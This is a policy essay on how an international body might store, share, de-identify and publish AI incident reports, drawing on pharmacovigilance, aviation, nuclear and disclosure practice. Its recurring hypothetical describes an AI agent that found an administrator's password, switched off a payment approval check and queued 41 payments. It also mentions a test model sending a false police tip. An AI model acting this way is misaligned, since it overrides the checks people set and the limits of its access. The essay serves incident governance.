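The World Health Organization began a programme for monitoring the side effects of medicines in 1968, after the thalidomide disaster. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs its database, VigiBase, which holds tens of millions of reports from more than 150 countries. A country can join without having a pharmaceutical industry, but it needs a national centre for collecting reports and has to submit a small batch of samples to show that it can send them in a usable form. A rare side effect may appear first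 in a country that imports all its medicines, and a rare failure in an AI agent could likewise appear first in a country that imports all its AI agents.

VigiBase gives different readers different views of the same reports:

- **National centres** can search the reports from all member countries, down to individual cases.
- **Researchers** can ask Uppsala for an extract of de-identified reports and have to accept conditions on its use.
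- **The public** can use a website called VigiAccess, opened in 2015, which gives totals for each medicine by type of reaction, age group, sex, year and continent. It does not display individual reports or name the countries that sent them.

VigiBase serves governments with very different laws and relations with one another, whereas the European agency sits above national regulators that share a body of law. VigiBase is therefore better evidence than the European medicines database that a worldwide membership can share a store of reports. Its public view consists of totals, so nobody had to write a separate public version of each report.

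An AI holding body could copy VigiBase's separate views but probably not its automatic totals. VigiBase has millions of reports, so a count for a whole continent conceals any single patient. An AI incident database might receive 60 reports in its first year, and if only one concerned an African hospital, the total for Africa would make that hospital easy to identify. Side-effect reports are also much safer to share, because learning that a medicine caused a rash in Peru does not help anyone cause harm. VigiBase has therefore never needed anything like the restricted technical annex.

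### Companies and independent researchers

Governments cannot repair AI systems themselves, so letting only officials read the reports would do little good. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Sharing incidents and threat information among AI labs, industry and government ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI assets, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for or own companies that sell AI security services. This is a reason for some caution about their recommendations, although incident sharing is not an obvious product for them to sell.

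National coordinators could pass member-only reports to companies in their own countries, as the nuclear regulators do. Developers could receive the reports about their own models, but only the lessons from reports about their competitors' models. Companies that use AI, such as hospital groups, could see more because they rarely compete with the developer.

Independent researchers can compare reports from many countries, which busy coordinators may never do, and they can check an originator's explanation if they have access to the evidence. Some checks take much more work than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on attacks that an AI model found on cryptography, points out that if an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it works. A subtler result may need a formal proof, and then often a human expert to check that it proves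 the right statement. AI incidents have a similar range. Anyone with a test copy of the payment software could confirm that the check can be switched off, but working out why the agent did it might take weeks with the full log.

Researchers who get such access should be named, declare who pays them and let staff check their drafts for dangerous details. They should also keep the right to say publicly that a summary is misleading, even if they cannot explain why. Without that right, a scheme could silence its best critics by giving them access.

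### What belongs in the annex

An annex would mostly hold four kinds of material, which need not all have the same readers or be stored in the same way.

| Material | In the hospital case | Who needs it | A reasonable way to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible attack steps | The commands the agent used to switch off the payment check | The software's maker and a few testers | With the maker; others read it under supervision |
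| Unrepaired weaknesses | The flaw in the payment software | The maker and agencies that have to warn users | Copies for named readers, deleted after the repair |
| Model internals | The developer's hidden instructions and training methods | Outside investigators, occasionally | With the developer, on request |
| Logs | The full record of what the agent did that night | Investigators comparing incidents | With the originator; staff answer queries about them |

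The model internals included in an incident report should not include the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No reader of the report needs them, and a copy would be worth more to a thief than everything else in the store. If an investigator has to run the model again, the developer can provide supervised access.

### Four ways to hold it

Giving copies to named readers is the most useful method because an engineer can load the log into ordinary tools, search it and test a repair against it. But each copy is only as safe as the reader's computer, and people keep files when they change jobs. Staff can put a hidden mark in each copy to identify the source of a leak, though this helps only after the leak has happened.

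In a reading room, readers see the material under supervision and take nothing away. The European Union and the United States used such rooms in the 2010s for draft texts of a trade agreement. Members of the German parliament complained that they had too little time and could not discuss the texts with experts. In May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the drafts, retyped to protect its source. A reading room would work even less well for a technical annex than for a treaty, because an annex may include a log of a million lines, which nobody can analyse without software. Reading rooms also favour countries that can afford to send people. A remote version, in which readers work on the holding body's computers and cannot download anything, solves much of this but can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

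The originator can also keep the material and show it on request. A breach at the holding body then can't expose the material, and a nervous company may be more willing to file. However, the company may delete the log, edit it, go out of business or take six months to reply. A partial remedy is for the company to deposit a cryptographic hash of the log when it files. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If the company later shows an investigator an altered log, the strings won't match. The hash can't restore a deleted log or reveal that the company left other logs out. OpenAI's outside investigators at first received only some of the transcripts, and a hash of that set would still have matched.

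The last method is to answer queries without handing over the material. Britain's OpenSAFELY service does this for health records. Researchers write their analysis using dummy data, the service runs it on the real records, and the researchers receive only the checked results. A member of an AI scheme could similarly ask how many logs contain an agent using a password it had found. This works well for counting things people already suspect, but poorly for noticing something new, which usually requires someone to read the logs. Answers can also reveal more in combination than they do separately. If one answer shows that three hospital incidents involved a certain payment product, and another shows that exactly two of them happened outside Portugal, the member can infer that the third happened in Portugal. Staff therefore have to keep a history of queries and refuse some that look harmless.

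### What a breach would cost

If one central store holds incident reports from 50 AI companies, an intelligence service could learn the weaknesses of all 50 by breaking into the store instead of into each company. International organizations are already targets. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence expelled four Russian officers who had parked a car full of Wi-Fi interception equipment beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectors whose confidentiality levels appear above. In January 2024 intruders got into a US government system that held security plans for chemical plants. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the system, found no evidence that they had taken the data but had to warn the plants that they might have.

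The closest case to a stolen annex happened at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an attacker had been reading the restricted part of its software bug database, using the password of a privileged user who had reused it on another website. The breach exposed about 185 restricted entries, 53 of which described severe weaknesses. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those by the time the attacker saw them. The other ten could still be exploited, one of them for almost a year, and Mozilla believed that the attacker had used at least one against Firefox users.

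Judging by those figures, the harm from a breach seems to depend heavily on how much of the stored material is still dangerous. Suppose a body that holds AI incident reports receives 120 annexes a year, each about a flaw that takes 60 days to repair. On an average day, about 20 of them (120 × 60/365) describe an unrepaired flaw. If staff delete the attack steps soon after each repair, a thief gets roughly those 20. If they delete nothing, the store holds 600 sets of steps after five years, and many will still work against users who never installed the repair. An investigator may want the old steps when a similar flaw appears, but the maker can keep them for that purpose.

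A breach would also reduce reporting. Originators would think their reports more likely to become public, and in the earlier model a modest rise in that probability was enough to make not reporting the better choice. If criminals learned of a company's flaw from the annex it had submitted, the holding body might never regain that company's trust. A new body should therefore probably begin by leaving logs and model internals with originators, and take custody of more material only after it has shown that it can protect a small amount.

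### Telling the maker first

Security researchers already have a routine for handling unrepaired flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, the maker prepares a repair, and then one or both publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install the repair if the maker meets the deadline. Without a deadline, a maker can leave a flaw open for years. The deadline puts pressure on the maker because the finder can publish without the maker's consent.

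An incident report should not replace this routine or slow it down. In the hospital case, the hospital group should tell the maker of the payment software that same morning, well before a national coordinator reads the report. The annex then needs only the product's name, the date the maker was told and the date a repair is due. Attack steps can stay out of the store until the flaw is fixed. In October 2023, dozens of security experts criticized a proposed EU law that would have required makers to report actively exploited flaws to government agencies within 24 hours. They warned that many agencies would then hold a running list of unrepaired flaws, which would attract spies and might tempt the agencies to exploit the flaws themselves.

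The routine is harder to follow when many companies share a flaw. In 2017 researchers told Intel and other chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, two related sets of weaknesses in most modern processors. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to do so six days early, because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and roughly worked out their purpose. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Intel had told some large customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. Intel had chosen readers who could help with repairs, but the US government thought it should have been told sooner because it was responsible for national security.

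### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In late 2026 two AI companies told one government first about mathematical weaknesses that their researchers had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers were testing unreleased models at the time, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. The discovery was not an incident, because no AI system had caused harm or misbehaved. But the withheld details were what an annex would contain, and people learned of them in stages.

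| When | Who was told | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | What the companies had found |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Enough to call the discovery new and valid |
| By 2 December | Some large technology companies | Unclear; they had private briefings |
| 2 December | The public | AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
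| 5 December | The public | Two of the companies' names and the mathematical nature of the weaknesses, but not the algorithms or methods |

The secret held for months while few people knew it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google also told the government about progress of this kind, though to a lesser extent, and that the administration asked the companies to pause such work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency heard from its American partner through classified channels. The British agency's chief technology officer would not say which algorithms were affected and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

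The public could act on very little information because the remedy did not depend on the details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move at once to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five other companies joined the call after the private briefings, according to *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (Political Wire, 2026). *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that British and Australian agencies supported it too. Australia's support does not prove that it had seen the findings.

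A 90-day deadline would have made no sense here because the weaknesses are in the mathematics. No single maker can repair them, so everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. American agencies have until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Some secrets about AI failures could also stay dangerous for years, so a body holding them would need review dates that allow for this.

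The secrecy also left people guessing, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several guesses from the first few days. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance told operators to remove and inferred that the discovery might be a non-quantum attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was broken, in the cryptographer's sense. The guidance does not say that any of the listed algorithms has been weakened, and the guesses may be wrong. Still, the protective advice gave outsiders clues, as the Linux changes had in 2018. Staff who put an algorithm's name in the annex would have to check that the advice in the public summary does not reveal it.

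Choosing the NSA as first reader is also a problem because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian points out that only people with classified access can tell whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. He also cites a Reuters report that it has proposed rules for further research of this kind, including a "first look" at findings. If that rule applied to incident reports, an American company could not send an annex to an international body until the NSA had read it and perhaps decided to withhold it.

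Anthropic has been more open about other results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. On 30 November it published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newer standards. According to Matishak and Martin, it had first shared those results with an outside panel of cryptographers and the US government. The outside panel is the better model for a holding body because it let people with no stake in the result judge the danger before publication.

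Each membership rule would have left out different people in December:

| Rule for reading the annex | Governments that could have read the findings | Who would have been left out |
|---|---|---|
| All UN members | All 193, including China and Russia | Companies and researchers, unless a government told them |
| Only states with frontier developers | Mainly the United States and China | Britain and most of the EU |
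| Only states that have filed reports | Unknown, but probably the larger users of AI | Small countries with nothing to report |
| The United States and chosen allies | The United States, Britain and perhaps a few others | China and any ally that was not chosen |

Under a rule admitting only states with frontier developers, China would have read the findings and Britain would have had to wait for the press release, nearly the reverse of what the United States did. In practice, the United States would not have allowed the findings into a store that China could read, so neither that rule nor universal membership would have given anyone more information. Opening an annex to many states can lead those with findings to put nothing in it.

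European governments might have gained most from a member-only report. Officials there had to assess the risk and reassure the public without reliable information, according to *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Azerbaijani site Зеркало.az. A member-only report could have listed which algorithms to replace first and left the method of attack in the annex. Naming the algorithms would have carried some risk, because a capable rival who learned the names would know where to look, and American companies are not the only ones with powerful models. But a government with thousands of systems to change needs to know where to start.

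None of the four rules would have given access to Valsorda, whose library other people's software depends on and who had to work from clues in a government advisory. Large companies got briefings, but much of the internet's cryptography is written by a few maintainers with no ministry or legal department to represent them. A holding body could list such maintainers for the most widely used software, ask them in advance to accept its conditions, and let them read an annex when their own code is at risk.

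## Removing developers' names from reports

A holding body can publish the embarrassing parts of a report and still protect the company involved by leaving out its name, provided readers cannot infer the name from the remaining details. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so they are easier to identify this way than airline pilots, who are far more numerous.

### Three practices called anonymity

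People use the word "anonymous" for three different arrangements.

| Practice | In the hospital case | Who knows the name | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous reporter | An engineer describes the near miss on a web form without giving a name | Nobody | Staff cannot ask the engineer anything |
| A named reporter whose identity staff later remove | The engineer gives a name and telephone number, answers questions, and staff then delete both | A few staff, for a few weeks | The engineer has to trust the staff |
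| A developer hidden from some readers | The public summary mentions "a developer", and the member-only report names it | Staff and member governments | Readers may guess the name, or a member may leak it |

The first two protect the person who files a report, while the third protects the company the report is about, which may not have filed it. A scheme can combine these protections, since an engineer who reports anonymously can still identify the developer.

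According to *National Confidential Reporting Schemes*, an unsigned guide to aviation reporting, the main drawback of anonymous reports is that nobody can call the reporter back. In the hospital case, an anonymous engineer might write that the agent used an administrator's password but forget to mention the log file. Staff would then have no way to learn about the file, which was the most useful fact to report.

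A form that promises "anonymity" without explanation could mislead a developer into thinking that other governments will not see its name. The form should state whose name staff will remove, when, and from which readers' copies.

### How NASA removes identities

NASA's aviation reporting system uses the second arrangement. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the procedure:

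1. A report arrives online or by post, and staff stamp it with the date and time.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the accident investigators, with the names still attached. The FAA receives both.
3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, analysts send a de-identified alert to an organization that can deal with it.
4. They combine reports of the same event into a single record.
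5. They select some reports for detailed analysis, classify them with standard codes and sometimes telephone the reporter.
6. They delete identifying details and return the top part of the form, called the identification strip, to the reporter.
7. Staff check the coding.
8. The record enters a public database, and staff destroy the original report.

The identification strip holds the reporter's name and contact details and serves as a receipt. A pilot who later faces a penalty can use the stamped strip to prove that the report arrived within the ten days required for the FAA's waiver. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so it cannot lose the name or hand it over. In 2021 the FAA wrote that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023.

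NASA (2021) describes the sixth step as a case-by-case process for people with operational expertise, who must protect the reporter and third parties without losing the safety lesson. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, they replace place names with generic ones such as "Airport ZZZ".

Alerts are different, because a warning about an unnamed airport would be useless. In 2023 NASA passed on a concern about taxiway markings in an alert that named Los Angeles airport but not the person who raised it. The airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

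NASA stopped removing the make and model of the aircraft from its database in 1995, according to the FAA. Its staff have since searched the database for a particular fault on the Boeing 737 at the FAA's request. An AI scheme that followed NASA's current practice would hide the hospital group's engineer but name the AI model, which in most cases identifies the developer. NASA's success is therefore poor evidence for protecting developers, though it is good evidence for protecting employees.

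The procedure would need to change for AI. Once NASA has returned a pilot's identification strip, it cannot tell whether the same pilot has reported five similar mistakes. That matters little with pilots, but a body holding AI incident reports would want to know if one developer's agents had misused passwords five times. It could delete the engineer's identity and replace the developer's name with the same code in every report. The code should not appear in public summaries, because anyone who identified the developer in one summary could then recognize it in all of them.

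The exception for crimes is also riskier. An agent that enters another company's systems may have done something that would be a crime if a person did it. If the holding body passed all such reports to prosecutors with developers' names attached, developers would have good reason not to report the most serious incidents.

### Eight developers and three details

A de-identified account of a pilot who misheard an instruction could describe any of many thousands of people. But AI development is concentrated in a small number of private companies, as Gekker and colleagues note. Suppose eight developers take part in a scheme and the holding body publishes an incident summary without naming the developer. The table shows how many of the eight still fit the summary as the reader learns more.

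| What the summary discloses | Developers that fit |
|---|---|
| A developer had an incident | 8 |
| The incident involved an agent product | 6 |
| The developer is a listed company | 3 |
| The incident happened during a security test in July | 1 |

Each detail would probably look harmless to someone sorting the report field by field, so staff also need to check the whole summary by counting how many developers fit it. They could require at least four and, if fewer fit, remove the least useful details first. "Listed company" adds nothing to the lesson, and "July" could become "this year". If four of the six agent developers ran security tests that year, the summary could still mention the agent and the test, which are the details engineers need.

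Even four candidates may be too few, because some readers know more than the public. If three developers could have been responsible, each innocent one can rule itself out, leaving two. If one innocent developer then tells a journalist that it wasn't involved, the other can identify the developer responsible. A former employee or a large customer might already know which developer it was.

News coverage can also identify a developer whose name staff have removed. Anyone reading about a security test that ended in a July 2026 break-in would think of OpenAI, which identified itself within days. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by late August the company was asking California to strengthen its AI safety law in response to the incident. Leaving OpenAI's name out of a summary would have protected nobody,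 and could have done harm if the summary contained unpublished facts that OpenAI had supplied on the understanding that readers would not connect them with it.

Staff should search the news for the incident before publishing a report. If the incident is already public, they can name the developer or leave out whatever the developer disclosed in confidence. They cannot do much if a newspaper identifies the developer a year later.

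### Statistics from a small number of reports

Publishing only totals seems safer. An American aviation rule, reproduced in *SE010*, distinguishes "de-identified" information, which omits the source's identity and people's names, from "summarized" information, which does not describe individual incidents. VigiBase's public totals, which draw on millions of reports, are summarized information.

An AI scheme would have far fewer reports. Suppose it receives 40 a year and sorts them into 12 categories, an average of 3.3 per category. Organizations that publish sensitive statistics often withhold any count below a set minimum, such as five, because a very small count can describe a single recognizable case. If each report were equally likely to fall into any category, a minimum of five would require the holding body to withhold about nine of the 12 counts. Real reports would probably cluster,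 so two or three common categories might reach the minimum. The holding body would still have to withhold the counts for rare categories, including any new kind of failure.

Withholding the small counts may not keep them secret. If the body publishes 11 of the 12 category counts and the total of 40, anyone can find the missing count by subtraction. Staff would have to withhold a second count, even if it was large enough to publish.

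There are several remedies, and each one loses something:

| Remedy | Example | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Broader categories | Four categories average ten reports each | A blocked payment and a break-in may both count as "unauthorized action" |
| Pooling over years | Three years of reports average ten per category | A sudden rise in the latest year is hard to see |
| Delay | The body publishes two years late | Many of the models are out of use, and old news stories can still identify the developer |
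| Withheld narrative | The body publishes codes but no description | Readers cannot follow how one event led to the next |
| Random noise | A count of 3 might appear as 1 or 5 | Small counts become unreliable |

The IAEA and NEA use the first two remedies in their nuclear overviews. The three categories in these overviews are so large that readers cannot identify a plant from a count.

Differential privacy is a rigorous form of the last remedy. It adds random noise to published figures so that any result is almost as likely with a particular report in the data as without it. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how close the two likelihoods must be. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise. With the standard method for counts, the average error is 1/ε, so an ε of 0.5 moves each count by two on average. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 300 but makes a count of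 3 unreliable.

Differential privacy requires more noise to hide a developer than to hide a single report. If one developer might have been involved in ten of the 40 incidents, the noise has to conceal all ten. The average error then rises from two reports to 20, while the average category contains only 3.3. Differential privacy may suit a database the size of VigiBase, but the counts published by a new AI scheme would be mostly noise.

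In a September 2026 paper on reports of attacks on AI agents, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardized reports avoid narrative text. They want each category to be broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports, but they don't specify that number. Rare combinations of narrow categories may identify someone or disappear when the publisher adds noise or withholds small counts, while overly broad categories hide real differences between incidents. They also suggest giving different amounts of detail to the public, to people who need to reproduce an incident and to courts.

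This advice would protect developers well, but with 40 reports a year it would leave the public with very little information. Aviation experience suggests that narratives are worth more than counts. The FAA describes the narratives in NASA's database as a rich source for understanding hazards, but warns against using the data to measure trends, because many events go unreported. A new AI scheme would have the same problem with under-reporting, so publishing only counts would give the public the less reliable part of its information.

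Staff may do better to write one narrative for each lesson instead of one for each incident. They could combine the hospital group's near miss with four similar reports and explain that agents had used passwords they found in log files. Readers would learn what to check but could not reconstruct any one case. The first incident of its kind has no similar reports to combine it with, so staff would have to choose between a vague account and some risk of identification.

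Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could learn about a competitor by submitting crafted reports and comparing them with the published totals. Suppose a company suspects that a rival had a rare kind of failure and files four invented reports in that category. The company then knows there was one genuine report if the body publishes a count of five, and none if the body withholds the count. National coordinators could make this harder by checking that an incident happened before they submit the report. A public web form without such checks would be much easier to abuse.

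### Whether to name the developer

There are good reasons for the public to know which developer was involved in an incident, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that more transparency would help consumers and the public make informed decisions, and found that the AI industry had not settled on norms for it. A hospital choosing between two payment agents would want to know that one of them had previously switched off a safety check. Someone whose medical records an agent had exposed might need the developer's name to make a complaint.

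Names also let readers see when the same developer fails repeatedly, since ten summaries about "a developer" could describe ten companies or one. Outside groups already compare named developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described OpenAI's plans for responding to incidents and found no information about a serious incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. It compared companies' published policies, and nobody could compare incidents in a similar way from summaries without names. However, simply ranking developers by their number of incidents would be misleading, because a developer with ten times as many customers could have more incidents even if its product was safer, and one that looked harder for failures would find more of them.

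Hiding the name can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. If three developers fit a summary, the two innocent ones may have to answer questions from customers, and each can protect itself only by denying involvement, which helps expose the third. Developers with good records might therefore prefer a scheme that names those responsible.

The main argument against naming is that developers would report less, or more vaguely. Agarwal and Nene (2025) write in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, a study of India's telephone networks, that operators are often reluctant to disclose AI incidents publicly because of commercial sensitivities and the risk to their reputation. They favour compulsory reporting with anonymized data. They did not measure how much operators hold back, but their account is consistent with the evidence from Danish aviation and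 the IMF.

A developer also risks being sued, in addition to damaging its reputation. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Removing OpenAI's name from an incident report would not have prevented the lawsuit, since the company had already identified itself. But a developer that knows of a failure nobody else has noticed might read about the lawsuit and decide to keep quiet.

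This argument is strongest when the developer files the report itself. If the hospital group files it, naming the developer does not embarrass the group, so the group has less reason to stay silent. A scheme could therefore withhold a developer's name from the public if the developer reported the incident within a fixed period. If the developer stayed silent and a customer reported the incident, the holding body would name the developer after giving it a chance to respond. This would reward prompt reporting, but customers would still not learn about serious failures that developers had reported on time.

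Another compromise is to tell member governments the developer's name but withhold it from the public, as the member-only report does in the hospital case. National coordinators could then warn the developer's customers in their own countries, and the holding body's staff could follow up on repeated failures. This seems the best default for a new scheme, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that a member might leak the name. In the earlier illustration, the risk of this was about 18% with 20 members.

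Governments also buy AI agents, so their purchasing departments might learn which ones fail, while a small clinic would not. A coordinator probably doesn't know which clinics use a particular agent, but the developer does, so the holding body could ask the developer to warn them. However, warning thousands of customers is almost the same as publishing the name. In practice, a developer's name can stay secret only when its customers don't need to act, such as when the developer has already repaired the agent for everyone.

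The holding body should therefore promise in advance to name a developer in a few circumstances, such as when customers have to act and the developer will not tell them, or when the same failure happens again after a warning. Developers that know these conditions before they file can avoid most of them through their own conduct, so these conditions should discourage reporting less than a general power to publish names would.

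### California's first summary

California will soon test how well anonymized summaries of AI incidents work. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

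The section that creates this duty does not define "anonymized" or set a minimum count. It lets the office pass individual incident reports to the governor, the legislature and other authorities, so California has a version of the compromise that allows officials, but not the public, to learn the developer's name. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an official list of required reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and showed no report filed by August 2026.

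The first summary may have very little in it. The law mostly limits critical safety incidents to events that cause death or bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that even the Hugging Face break-in did not reach the state's reporting threshold. If only one incident qualifies, there is nothing to aggregate it with. An AI failure that killed someone would also probably be in the newspapers long before the summary, so leaving out the developer's name would protect the developer least in the most serious cases.

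Later summaries could cover more incidents. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that include expanding safety incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A lower reporting threshold would make it harder to identify individual developers in the summaries.

More summaries from other places would make developers easier to identify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If those states also published summaries, one might give the month of an incident, another the type of product and a third the kind of harm. A reader could combine the three to identify a developer that no single summary revealed. An international body would have to check its own summary against all of them before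 publishing.

When California's first report appears, it will be worth checking how many incidents it includes, whether it explains what the office left out, and whether journalists can name the developers within a few weeks. If it includes no incidents, it will be evidence about the reporting threshold, not about anonymization.

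## Deciding what the public is told and when

California's yearly summary may describe an incident many months after anyone could have acted on it. People whose records an agent has copied need to be told about it within days. Companies that run the same agent can usually wait a few weeks, while researchers looking for patterns need to see many incidents together. The body that holds the reports should therefore plan a separate release for each of these three groups.

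### Three releases

| Release | Contents | Deadline | Who writes it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to those affected | Which of the recipient's systems or records the incident touched, when, what to do now and whom to call | 24 hours after discovery if the harm is continuing, otherwise 72 hours | The company that discovers the incident | Nobody outside the company; the national coordinator gets a copy |
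| Summary of one incident | What happened, what stopped it, what others should check and what is still unknown | 30 days after discovery | Staff of the holding body | A release officer at the holding body, after the originator has had five working days to comment |
| Periodic digest | Failures that recur, remedies that worked, corrections to earlier summaries and the number of reports still closed | Every three months | Staff, with help from outside engineers | The head of the holding body |

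The deadlines are suggestions, but the first row is close to existing law. According to Fischer and Presta, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from the start of 2027 New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. These laws cover reports to the authorities, but the people affected need the information at least as urgently, because they can change a password or disconnect a server.

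A warning needs no outside approval because it goes privately to a few recipients and does not have to explain why the incident happened. A copy goes to the national coordinator in case the original reaches the wrong person.

Most near misses can go into the digest without a separate summary. A separate summary is worthwhile if the incident affected anyone outside the originator, if other organizations can use the summary to protect themselves, or if the public already knows about the incident and is relying on rumour.

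The originator should be able to comment on a summary but not veto it. In the CircleID commentary *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina takes this position on the Linux Foundation's proposed exchange for AI security findings. Accascina would let the organization involved correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. Reports would stay confidential, and lessons would be public by default.

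Accascina's model for publishing lessons is CALLBACK, a NASA bulletin based on pilots' reports. Anyone can read it, including pilots who don't work for an airline. An AI digest could similarly cover one subject per issue, such as passwords that agents find in files. If it came out every three months, it would reach engineers while the models were still in use, unlike the nuclear overviews.

All the deadlines run from discovery, because a company cannot report an incident it does not know about, but this sets no limit on how long discovery can take. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which came before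 the discovery. A company that rarely checks its logs could meet every deadline. Each summary should therefore give the interval between the incident and its discovery, so that readers can see which companies are slow to find incidents.

### A model summary

The hospital group's near miss is an example of what a summary might contain after 30 days. At that point, the payment software still has its flaw, and the location of the password is still withheld under its 60-day review.

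> **Incident summary 14, version 1 (preliminary)**
>
> An approval check blocked a payment by an AI agent at a large organization. The agent found an administrator's password, switched off the check and queued 41 payments. An employee cancelled them the next morning, and the organization lost no money. The order of events is confirmed from system records, but it is not yet known why the agent did not ask for approval. The secretariat recommends keeping approval checks on accounts that agents cannot reach and setting an alarm for any check that is switched off. It is withholding one detail and will review that decision within 30 days. It will mark any correction at the top of this page.

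The summary leaves out the country, the month, the developer and the fact that the organization runs hospitals. None of these would help a reader prevent a repeat. Readers are told that something has been left out. This might encourage a thief to guess what it is, but readers who later discovered an undisclosed omission would have less reason to trust the next summary.

A month later, version 2 would add one sentence: "The password was in an old log file, so search yours." By then the coordinators would have warned the organizations most at risk.

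### When danger should override secrecy

An originator may want a report kept confidential while other people are still in danger. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, have addressed this problem for disease outbreaks since 2007. Article 11 governs what the WHO does with the information it receives.

In general, the WHO must send all member states, in confidence and as soon as possible, whatever they need to respond to a health risk. It does this mainly through a password-protected website for national contact offices. The rule is stricter for information that a state has itself supplied by notifying or consulting the WHO. The WHO can use that information to verify and assess the event, but cannot make it generally available to other states unless the reporting state agrees or one of four conditions applies:

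- The WHO has determined that the event is an international public health emergency.
- The WHO has confirmed that the disease or contamination is spreading internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The travel or trade that might be affected requires immediate international measures.

The WHO has to consult the state where an event is happening before sharing information about it, but does not need the state's consent. Once it has given the information to other states, it may tell the public, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. In January 2020, for example, the WHO published a notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan that the city's health commission had already announced.

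The amendments that states adopted in 2024 have been in force since 19 September 2025, except for states that rejected them, such as the United States. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which also meets the first condition. They did not give the WHO more power to inform the public, although an independent panel on the handling of Covid-19 had recommended in 2021 that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without governments' prior approval.

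An AI holding body should copy the WHO's duty to consult without needing consent, and its practice of agreeing on the conditions for disclosure in advance. But the WHO's rule that information must already be public would work badly for AI. Journalists tend to hear of an outbreak because it fills hospital wards, whereas a flaw in a payment agent can affect thousands of organizations without any of them noticing. The holding body would then have to wait for a leak before it could inform the public.

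A better test would let the holding body overrule the originator's objection to disclosure when people outside the body are at risk now and could reduce that risk if they knew about it, and nobody else has warned them or can reach them all. The body should then publish only what those people need to reduce the risk.

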